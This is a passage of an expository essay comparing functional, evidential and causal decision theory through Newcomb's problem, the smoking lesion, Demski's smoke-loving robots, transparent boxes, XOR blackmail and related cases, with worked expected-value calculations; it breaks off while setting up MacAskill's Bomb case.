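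Levinstein and Soares accept the verdict in a similar case. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a blue-eyed agent knows that the predictor looks only at eye color, FDT tells her to take both. But they interpret dependence more broadly than MacAskill does. In their view, even a predictor who doesn't run a copy of you, and only looks up your future location in a reliable appointment book, depends on your function, because the book would have listed a different location if your function had a different output, whereas your eyes would still have been blue.

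This example doesn't separate FDT from EDT if the agent knows the relevant facts. As one commenter on MacAskill's essay observed, an English agent who one-boxes can't get the million if the predictor never fills the box for the English. She can't get it by two-boxing either, so EDT recommends taking both boxes and collecting the $1,000. An evidential agent would one-box only if she didn't know her nationality or didn't know how the predictor worked.

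Abram Demski, who works on this family of decision theories, suggested in his comments that nationality might not be wholly independent of the agent's function. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children that influenced how they think about such choices. If you are one of them, supposing that your function had a different output might mean supposing that the other readers chose differently too. That would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. Demski was also willing to accept two-boxing where no such link exists. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

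### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He starts with a physical process S, similar to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, that inclines people to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT recommends two-boxing. He then supposes that S affects the money through another agent, who examines S and fills the box if S will lead you to one-box. Now there is a predictor, and MacAskill presumes that FDT will recommend one-boxing.

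MacAskill places other cases between these, in which the second agent understands less and less of what it is doing. In another series, S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. Somewhere along each series, FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

EDT need not switch. If 99% of choices match the contents of the box at every stage, and the agent knows nothing that screens off her choice, EDT always recommends one-boxing. But an evidential agent who could feel the inclination that S gives her might two-box at the lesion end and one-box at the predictor end. Where she switched would depend on what she knew about herself, not on how sophisticated S was.

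An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, disputed the first series, arguing that if S is upstream of your decision, it stays upstream when somebody looks at it, so adding an observer doesn't give FDT a reason to one-box. They also denied that sudden switches are a problem, since if one hotel's price gradually rises above another's, at some point you change hotels. Demski similarly replied that an option worth 1 beats one worth 0.999, and a tiny change can reverse their order. CDT can also switch suddenly when an agent is unsure about a problem's causal structure and its confidence shifts slightly.

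These replies work only if the values of the options change gradually. When the two hotels cost the same, it hardly matters which one you choose. But if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing under FDT jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 when S crosses the line, and MacAskill finds this jump implausible.

One way to smooth it out is to let dependence come in degrees, which requires the missing theory of similarity. The other is to let the agent be unsure which side of the line S is on. Levinstein and Soares give a general version of FDT that averages over the graphs the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent has confidence g that S depends on its function in the way a 99% accurate predictor would, the advantage of one-boxing is $979,000 × g − $1,000 × (1 − g). This changes smoothly with g and becomes positive when g passes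 1/980, or about 0.1%. A functional agent with any serious doubt about S would therefore one-box through much of the series, as an evidential agent does. Averaging doesn't help an agent who knows exactly what S is and how it works, so FDT still needs degrees of dependence in that case.

### Are two systems running the same algorithm?

MacAskill also argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't and omits it whenever ours would. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.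 MacAskill thinks physics alone can't settle which description is right. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm would then depend on an arbitrary interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic (each state of one corresponds to a state of the other) and that this is enough. If a simulation of you thinks in French, you can compare the outcome when you think "two-box" and it thinks "deux boîtes" with the outcome when you think "one-box" and it thinks "une boîte". The relevant correspondence is the one that affects what is in the box.

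The example is also a weaker objection to an account based on dependence than to one based on sameness. On either reading of the minus sign, the foreign display would be different if the sum were different, so both displays depend on the sum. MacAskill anticipates this kind of reply and believes the problem would return for any account of dependence between different algorithms, because most accounts of physical computation allow a single process to run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might have the same structure as the FDT algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, which could distort the value of every option.

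Demski concedes that this is a big challenge. He says a satisfactory account of computation shouldn't have this consequence, but he doesn't claim to have one. He sees some reasons for hope, including a toy model called modal UDT, in which a deterministic agent has a well-defined set of possibilities to consider, based on what it can and can't prove about itself. He also suggests that an agent's suppositions about its function could be subjective, as probabilities already are for many theorists, though he admits that the added indeterminacy is still a drawback. And he thinks we need facts about which computations are happening to answer other questions too, such as whether an organism is suffering. That last argument will persuade only people who think minds are computational.

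The objection is weaker against EDT. An evidential agent can ask how often the predictor has been right about people like her, without deciding whether the predictor ran her algorithm. Demski argues that EDT isn't entirely safe, because an agent that is a computer program might be able to prove which act it will take, and then it can't condition on the others. But if MacAskill is right about the indeterminacy, EDT gives definite advice in some problems where FDT doesn't. In those problems, the theories would fail to agree without recommending opposite acts.

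### How many people share your reasoning?

Some people sympathetic to FDT suspect that very few agents share a given human's decision function. If someone worked out the mathematics, they think, the class of agents who share it for a typical decision might contain only copies of that person in other possible universes. Humans don't follow a clean decision procedure. Two people who seem similar may differ in their attitudes to risk, the moral rules they accept and what they expect others to do, and any of these differences could change how they reach a decision.

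If this is right, FDT gives people much the same advice as CDT about dealing with one another. It would also undercut Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions, at least for human voters, because a coalition needs many voters whose choices depend on the same function. Agents with more computing power might form larger groups of this kind, because they could adopt simpler procedures and simulate one another. Even then, an agent that suspected it was being simulated might rush to make commitments that improved its bargaining position.

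Others expect a finished version of FDT to count partial similarity, so that dependence would weaken gradually as people became less alike. FDT's recommendation would then depend heavily on the amount at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 0.2% chance that a stranger shares your reasoning is enough for FDT to recommend cooperating if defecting earns an extra $1,000, but far too small if it earns an extra $150,000.

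EDT has no corresponding reason to shrink the class, because two people's choices can correlate even if they reason quite differently. If the class really is tiny, and a person's choice matches a stranger's 60% of the time for reasons she doesn't know, EDT recommends that she cooperate and FDT recommends that she defect, even if defecting gains her only an extra $1,000. If she knew enough about her upbringing and attitudes to explain the whole correlation, EDT would also recommend defecting.

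## Does the smoking lesion problem separate them?

In the smoking lesion problem, the hidden common cause is a medical condition instead of a shared upbringing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describe an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Some people in this world have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. An agent has to decide whether to smoke, and she can't find out whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

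EDT does well in Newcomb's problem, so FDT's proponents have to look elsewhere for EDT's mistakes. They also want to answer the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In both problems, something the agent's act can't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to accept a sure $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking, while EDT, as people usually apply it, recommends taking one box and not smoking. FDT is meant to recommend taking one box and smoking.

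### Working out the two answers

To calculate EDT's answer, Yudkowsky and Soares reuse their probability table for Newcomb's problem with new names. Smoking replaces taking both boxes, the lesion replaces a disposition to take both boxes, and death replaces an empty box. In this table, everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody who refrains has it. The agent's chance of survival is 99% given that she refrains and 1% given that she smokes. Refraining therefore has the same value as taking one box, $990,000, and smoking has the same value as taking both, $11,000, so EDT recommends refraining.

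In FDT's analysis, the lesion changes what the agent wants and therefore which decision function she computes. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. There are then two decision functions, one for each group, and the agent can't tell which she is running.

Suppose she has the lesion and is therefore running the smoking-lovers' function. FDT has her compare what happens if that function outputs "smoke" or "refrain". Neither output changes p, the probability that she has the lesion. If she has it, this function controls her act, and smoking gains her $1,000. If she doesn't, the other function controls her act, and this one's output makes no difference. The expected payoff is therefore p × $1,000 higher if the function outputs "smoke".

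For example, if p is 0.5 and people without the lesion never smoke, "smoke" is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500 and "refrain" is worth $500,000. FDT recommends smoking whenever p is above zero.

A thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work supports treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently. In it, a CDT agent can make two binding commitments, one to take a single box, before the predictor makes the forecast, and one not to smoke, before any cancer develops. She would accept the first because it would cause the predictor to fill box B, but refuse the second because it would cost her $1,000 without improving her chance of survival. Even an agent who cares only about causes can therefore see that the predictor responds to how she will choose and the lesion doesn't.

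### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by considering what the agent would know about herself. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them love smoking, a woman who has it should notice the desire, or "tickle". Noticing it raises the probability that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence that she does.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 90% love smoking, compared with 10% of those without it. Of the people who love smoking, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. The lesion affects whether people smoke only by affecting whether they love smoking.

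| | Smoke | Have the lesion | Refrain | Have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love smoking | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Don't love smoking | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Everyone | 450 | 365 (81%) | 550 | 135 (25%) |

An evidential agent who used the bottom row would value smoking at about $196,000 and refraining at about $749,000. A woman who knows that she loves smoking uses the top row instead. In that row, the probability of the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes, so her chance of survival is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so EDT recommends smoking, as FDT does.

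The defence assumes that the lesion and smoking are independent given the agent's desire. One contribution to the online discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* calls this a reasonable way to complete the problem, which otherwise lacks the detail needed to determine EDT's answer. Ahmed concludes instead, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) agrees, that if you can sense whether you have the tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion problem, so your choice can't show which theory is correct.

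That paper also describes a possibility the defence seems to miss, which is that the lesion might influence which decision theory people follow rather than what they want. Suppose everyone with the lesion follows CDT and everyone without it follows EDT. For someone who didn't know which theory she followed, refraining would be evidence that she lacked the lesion. But a woman who knew she followed EDT would already know she lacked it, so she could smoke without learning anything bad. If all EDT followers reasoned this way, both groups would smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion.

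### A table that can't be true of everyone

EDT's defenders can also argue that the probability table, borrowed from Newcomb's problem, would be false for people who follow EDT and believe the table. Suppose everyone is like this. Then nobody smokes, and if half of them have the lesion, half of the people who refrain will die of cancer, not the 1% that the table gives.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, writing that the evidential agent's probability distribution "lies to her". For it to be accurate, they say, she would have to live among people who decide differently and be unaware both of this and of her own desires. They also accept Eells's complaint that the problem is contrived. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Their abstract nevertheless lists it among FDT's successes.

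EDT agents might not smoke even though the table is false. If nobody smokes, smoking is no evidence of the lesion, so those who would enjoy it should start. Once they do, and people without the lesion still refrain, smoking becomes evidence of the lesion and the smokers should stop. Without the tickle defence, there seems to be no stable outcome in which EDT agents all make the same choice.

### Does self-knowledge make EDT take both boxes?

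Eells thought that self-knowledge would also lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger defends a modest version of this idea in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Earlier writers had used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that agents can't break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspection. Huttegger argues that they can if the models represent rational deliberation adequately. If this works in Newcomb's problem, the tickle defence makes EDT agree with FDT in the smoking lesion problem but disagree with it in Newcomb's problem, where FDT takes one box.

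In Newcomb's problem, knowing one's desires isn't enough to screen off the prediction. Nearly everyone who faces the problem wants the money, yet some take one box and others take two, and the predictor is right about 99% of both groups. The lesion acts before the agent starts deliberating, by giving her a desire she can notice, but the predictor models the deliberation that leads from her desires to her act. To screen off the prediction, she would have to know everything about herself that the predictor used, which may amount to knowing her conclusion before she reaches it.

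Suppose she notices halfway through that she is leaning towards one box. If the predictor looked only at people's early leanings, she learns nothing more about box B from her final choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT does too, if the leaning is an input to her decision function and not something the function produces. But if the predictor models the whole deliberation, the model will include her noticing the leaning. If noticing it makes her switch to taking both boxes, the model will include that switch too.

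Jeffrey's idea of ratification goes further than the tickle defence. It requires an agent to choose an act that she would still prefer once she was confident of choosing it. Suppose she has decided to take one box, so that box B is 99% likely to be full. If the prediction depends on her decision and not on what she then does, taking both boxes despite that decision would be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one. Her decision therefore fails the test. If she has instead decided to take both, doing so is worth $11,000 and taking one would be worth $10,000, so that decision passes. Ratification therefore recommends two-boxing, and with the same figures it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

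This calculation treats an act that goes against her decision as a slip that the predictor did not foresee. In ordinary EDT, the value of taking both boxes depends on s, the probability that she slipped given that she took both. Box B is then full with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × s, and taking both is worth $11,000 + $980,000 × s. This beats $990,000 only if s exceeds 979/980, or about 99.9%. An evidential agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance that her two-boxing would be deliberate will still take one box.

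Yudkowsky and Soares interpret ratification, and the extended "meta-tickle" version of Eells's defence, as ways of driving the agent's probability of one-boxing down to zero. EDT then excludes one-boxing, and she takes both boxes. But EDT's formula doesn't require that probability to fall to zero. An evidential agent has to use what she knows about her desires, but she doesn't have to become certain of a choice she hasn't made. She can smoke because of the tickle defence and still take one box, as FDT recommends.

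### Robots that don't know what they like

The tickle defence doesn't work for an agent who has no access to her own desires. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant says that it does apply to ideal Bayesian agents, who update all their beliefs by the rules of probability, so it is hard to construct formal cases in which updateless EDT and updateless CDT differ. But he adds that no actual agent is an ideal Bayesian, so the question remains open.

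Demski constructed such a case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He thought updateless EDT, which selects a whole policy in advance, could plausibly handle every example that seemed to need causal reasoning, and he wanted to test this. He also wanted to examine a possible justification for CDT, that it might agree with EDT for an ideal agent who could condition on every input to its decision. On this view, CDT would correct the mistakes EDT makes for other agents by ignoring the correlations that those inputs would have screened off.

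Demski imagines robots with two parts. The first part holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no information about what the robot values. The second part calculates the value of each act from these beliefs and the robot's utility function, which gives the value of each outcome. The first part has no access to this calculation, so the robot uses its utility function to choose but can learn what it values only from its own acts.

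Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
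| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

Demski has the robots follow EDT but occasionally pick an act at random, so that no act has probability zero. Robots who don't love smoking smoke only as a result of these random picks. If smoke-lovers smoked equally rarely, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 0.5 × −90 + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and refraining at −50, so it would smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, almost every robot that smoked would be doomed and almost every robot that refrained would be safe. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at about −90 and refraining at about 0, so it would refrain.

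The balance lies in between, where smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots. Smoking then raises their probability of destruction from 50% to 60%, which offsets the 10 that smoking is worth to them. The expected value of smoking is 0.6 × −90 + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as refraining. If random choices make the other robots smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time, so they miss nearly all the pleasure of smoking without escaping the hunter.

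A commenter worked out the balance for other populations. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 0.9, the smoke-lovers smoke 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times as often as the other robots. Above 0.9, even a 100% risk of destruction is less than 10 percentage points above the average risk, so smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, or about 53% when n is 0.95. The commenter confirmed both formulas with a simulation.

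CDT recommends that every smoke-lover smoke, since smoking doesn't affect who is on the list. FDT recommends the same if we apply the method Yudkowsky and Soares used for the lesion. Setting the smoke-lovers' function to "smoke" changes the robot's act only if it is a smoke-lover, which has a probability of 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

The steelman therefore separates EDT from FDT as well as from CDT. At the exact balance, EDT ranks the two acts equally and so permits smoking, but it would no longer permit smoking if all the smoke-lovers smoked. Suppose we put one smoke-lover that follows EDT among robots that follow FDT. All the FDT smoke-lovers smoke, so the EDT robot expects about −90 from smoking and about 0 from refraining, and it refrains. An FDT robot with the same beliefs smokes. This refutes the claim that the two rules agree whenever the agents have the same beliefs.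 It doesn't refute the claim about well-informed agents, because these robots don't know what they value.

Changing the reference class doesn't help the evidential robot either. If it drew its probabilities only from smoke-lovers, it would smoke, because smoke-lovers are certain to be destroyed whatever they do. But it has no evidence that it is a smoke-lover.

### Updateless reasoning and defective design

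Demski says that updateless EDT makes the same mistake. Updateless reasoning helps when an observation has misled the agent, because the agent can choose its policy as if it had not yet observed anything. These robots have observed nothing, so they could only step back to a time before they had utility functions, when they would have had nothing to maximise.

One commenter replied that this depends on what counts as a policy. If a robot may choose a program that consults its true utility function, there is an equilibrium in which robots of both types turn themselves into CDT agents, though worse equilibria also exist. Another comment disputed this, arguing that a robot that doesn't love smoking, but doesn't know it, would fear that its CDT successor might smoke. The robot would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into the successor, but that choice would give it evidence about its own values,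 which would probably remove any reason to switch.

The simplest answer is that the robots are badly designed. Demski agrees, but he doesn't think the design is an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems or an especially bad model of people's ignorance of their own values. A commenter argued that the problem requires a design this defective. If an agent has access to its internal states just before it applies its decision theory, and only those states influence the output, then cutting the arrows into the output makes no difference, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. The response was that nobody has a good account of causal graphs for logical facts, so it isn't obvious that they have this structure.

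The same commenter tried to find a better-designed agent that EDT would mislead. This agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It thinks success is 50% likely, but it can lose 10 to run a calculation that will change this estimate to either 1% or 99%. Running the calculation and attempting the mission only if the answer is 99% is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5. Attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. The commenter thought evidential agents could not settle on always running the calculation. If they did, an agent that saw itself attempting the mission would infer that it had found success to be 99% likely. Attempting the mission without calculating would then seem worth 89, so the agent would skip the calculation. The commenter expected such agents to calculate most of the time but sometimes to attempt the mission without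 calculating.

But EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the calculation. Agents who attempt the mission without calculating fail half the time, so EDT recommends calculating first. The commenter accepted that the example was based on a mistake, but suggested that it still showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

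### Payoffs that mislead CDT

Another commenter argued that the robots' ignorance can lead CDT to recommend equally bad choices. In this version, robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure, but if it survives, it becomes ill and loses 100. Other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not they survive, and not smoking is worth 0 to every robot.

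The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover before it becomes ill, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know its type, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −90 = −40 and refrains. The commenter said that an EDT smoke-lover will smoke, because only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to, so smoking shows that it is one and is worth about 10. With these payoffs, FDT also recommends smoking, since setting the smoke-lovers' function to "smoke" again gains 0.5 × 10 = 5.

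EDT's success here depends on how smoke-lovers already behave. If robots sometimes smoke at random, as in Demski's version, EDT gives smoking a value above 0 for a smoke-lover only if more than 90% of the robots who smoke are smoke-lovers, which requires smoke-lovers to smoke more than nine times as often as other robots. If both groups start out smoking equally rarely, EDT values smoking at −40, as CDT does, and smoke-lovers never choose to smoke. FDT recommends smoking in both cases.

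A defender of CDT answered with a story that has the same structure. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody is sure which kind they are. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds, worth 10 to them, but gives evil people unbearable itching for life. If most people are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. A good person might feel warmth at the thought of wielding it and take this as a sign of being good, but the problem excludes such a "tickle". If leaving the sword alone is right, the case counts against FDT as well as EDT. Under FDT, the good people's function would output "take the sword", because this output never controls what an evil person does.

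Demski's attempt to satisfy both sides resembled ratification. For each act, the agent would revise its beliefs as if it had chosen that act, then calculate how much better the act was than the alternative given those beliefs. This makes smoke-lovers smoke in his original case. With the commenter's payoffs, however, a smoke-lover who refrains may still think it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so refraining beats smoking by 40, while smoking can beat refraining by at most 10. Demski accepted that the proposal failed.

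The commenter who devised these payoffs blamed the robots' calculation rather than EDT. A smoke-lover allows that it may be the other type of robot, but still values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. If every robot instead valued each possibility as that type of robot would, they would all make the same calculation, and a robot's choice would not be evidence of its type. With Demski's payoffs, smoking would be worth 0.5 × −90 + 0.5 × −1 = −45.5 and refraining −50, so EDT would recommend smoking to all the robots. FDT would too, because they would now all be running the same function.

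An evidential robot could also keep the faulty arithmetic but condition on the smoke-lovers' function outputting "smoke" instead of on its own smoking. That output is no evidence of the robot's type, so smoking would score 5 higher than not smoking, as it does under FDT. But both this method and FDT require a smoke-lover's decision-making to pick out the right function while its beliefs leave open which function it is running.

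## Do they differ once the agent has seen something?

The condition under which EDT and FDT must agree doesn't cover agents who have observed something. An evidential agent excludes every possibility in which she saw something else. A functional agent considers what would follow from each output her function might give for the input she received, and she may find that, given some outputs, she would probably never have received that input.

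EDT and FDT usually still recommend the same choice after the agent has seen something. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, worries that a theory that judges choices by your earlier expectations would still recommend avocado. Demski, commenting on the essay, replies that preferring hummus and preferring avocado are different inputs, and the decision function can give a different output for each. Say you were 70% confident that you would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 and the other 6. By those earlier expectations, always picking avocado was worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, while picking whichever you turned out to prefer was worth 10, so FDT recommends hummus, as EDT does.

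The theories can disagree when what the agent would do on seeing something helps to determine whether she sees it.

### Two transparent boxes

Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. As Yudkowsky and Soares present it, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave behind the $1,000 in box A upon seeing both boxes full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent sees that box B is full.

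Once the agent sees that box B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking both. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the calculation, because the agent can see what the prediction was.

The functional agent compares two outputs her function might give for the input "box B is full". The table applies to an agent who would take both boxes if she found box B empty.

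| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Box B is full, she gets $1,000,000 | Box B is empty, she gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Box B is empty, she gets $1,000 | Box B is full, she gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

FDT therefore recommends taking only box B, even though she can see the million dollars in it. (The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case also conditions on the box being full. Taken literally, it would give EDT's answer, but their calculation and their general rule both let the contents vary with the output.)

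The functional and evidential agents both see that box B is full and are equally sure of it, but they choose differently. For the functional agent, box B is empty only in the hypothetical situation she uses to evaluate taking both boxes.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue an agent dying in the desert only if convinced that she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. Once she is in the city, EDT recommends keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying.

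Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this comes from how the stories are told, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They also point out that an evidential agent who knew in advance that she would face the transparent boxes would bind herself to take only one. An FDT agent acts as she would have bound herself to, so she doesn't need to bind herself beforehand.

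Schwarz disagrees. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that taking both boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars. He and the proponents of FDT agree that one-boxers end up richer, but he doesn't think this settles which choice is rational.

### A letter about termites

FDT's proponents have a second case, XOR blackmail, in which EDT's advice costs money without bringing any benefit. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts what she would do on receiving a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements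 is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She has just received the letter, which explains all this. EDT recommends paying, because paying implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

To calculate FDT's answer, suppose that 1% of houses have termites:

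| Output on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying affects when the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. FDT recommends refusing, which saves $990 on average. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

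Each side can support its answer with statistics from a different group of homeowners. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse. The predictor writes to 9,900 of the payers, none of whom has termites, and to 100 of the refusers, all of whom do. Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, but among all homeowners, payers lose more on average. Under EDT, the homeowner should use the figures for people who received the letter, since she is one of them.

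EDT and FDT can still disagree when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the house has termites. A homeowner who receives the letter then has a 50% chance of termites if she refuses to pay and about a 0.01% chance if she pays. Her expected loss is $500,000 if she refuses and about $1,100 if she pays, so EDT still recommends paying. FDT compares the average losses of the two policies, which are $10,000 for refusing and about $10,980 for paying, so it still recommends refusing.

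Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't apply. No hidden cause influences both the homeowner's choice and the termites. Before the letter comes, 1% of payers and 1% of refusers have termites, so her choice is no evidence of whether she has them. The correlation appears only among people who receive the letter, because the predictor selects them by whether they have termites and whether they would pay. However well the homeowner knows her own desires and reasoning, the letter still implies that she has termites if she refuses.

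Ratification doesn't help either, provided the predictor foresees what she will actually do. Suppose she has decided to pay. If she refused at the last moment, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the letter would mean that she had termites. So she still prefers to pay, and her decision passes the test. A decision to refuse fails it, because she would then prefer to pay.

If the predictor foresaw only her decision, and not a last-minute slip, ratification would instead recommend refusing. A homeowner who had decided to pay could infer that she had no termites, and would then prefer to keep her $1,000. One who had decided to refuse could infer that she had termites, and paying would only add to her losses. Ratification likewise recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee slips.

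Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only other way to stop an evidential agent from paying is to make her certain she won't pay, so that EDT excludes paying as an option. But someone would first have to work out the right choice for her and persuade her that she would make it.

### Paying not to know

An evidential agent may also pay to avoid information. Suppose someone offers the agent a blindfold before the predictor makes its forecast about the transparent boxes, and the predictor will know whether she is wearing it. Without the blindfold, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor will probably foresee this, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With the blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. EDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

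A functional agent would pay nothing for the blindfold. She expects $990,000 with it and $990,010 without it, because if the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty, she can see this and take the $1,000 from box A.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the economic principle that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. A defender of EDT can reply that the principle applies only when nobody else reacts to what the agent learns, and here the predictor does. But the predictor reacts to the functional agent too, and she loses nothing by looking. The evidential agent loses because she knows her later self will use the information in a way she now regrets.

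Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar case, Optional Newcomb. After the predictor has made the forecast, the experimenters tell the agent that they will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor is reliable about both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. EDT recommends paying, because agents who don't look then take one box and probably find the million. They accept that this may be a problem for EDT, but not a very serious one, because the agent would rather commit herself to taking one box, and since she can't, it is worth a small fee to keep her later self from taking both.

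They think EDT does worse in a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they put him through two rounds in which a light flashes. After tails, the light is red 90% of the time and green 10%, and after heads it is the other way round. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round, so he can't tell whether he is in the first round or the second. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

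Imagine 2,000 prisoners in John's position, 1,000 whose coin landed heads and 1,000 whose coin landed tails. If none of them pays, they see 2,000 red flashes in total, and 1,800 of these (90%) appear to prisoners who face torture. If they all pay whenever they see red, they see 2,180 red flashes, and 1,890 of these (86.7%) appear to prisoners who face torture. Paying makes red flashes more common, so each one is weaker evidence of tails.

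John doesn't know which flash he is seeing, so his probability of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein get these figures from a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, which makes the main theories of self-locating belief agree. EDT recommends paying, since he would happily give a dollar or two for that reduction. But the captors torture half of the prisoners whether they pay or not. FDT recommends that John keep his money, because the result of the coin toss doesn't depend on the output of his decision function.

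This example requires only someone who knows that he will act the same way twice, not an uncanny predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the tickle defence can't help, because the correlation depends on what John chooses and not on any urge he feels beforehand. They concede that a ratification requirement would probably change what EDT recommends, but are sceptical of such requirements, partly because these sometimes forbid every available act.

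### A bomb in the left-hand box

In these cases, many people find FDT's advice at least as sensible as EDT's. MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is meant to show that FDT can give much worse advice. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You can see a bomb in Left, and her note says she predicted you would take Right. If you take Left, you will burn slowly to death. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

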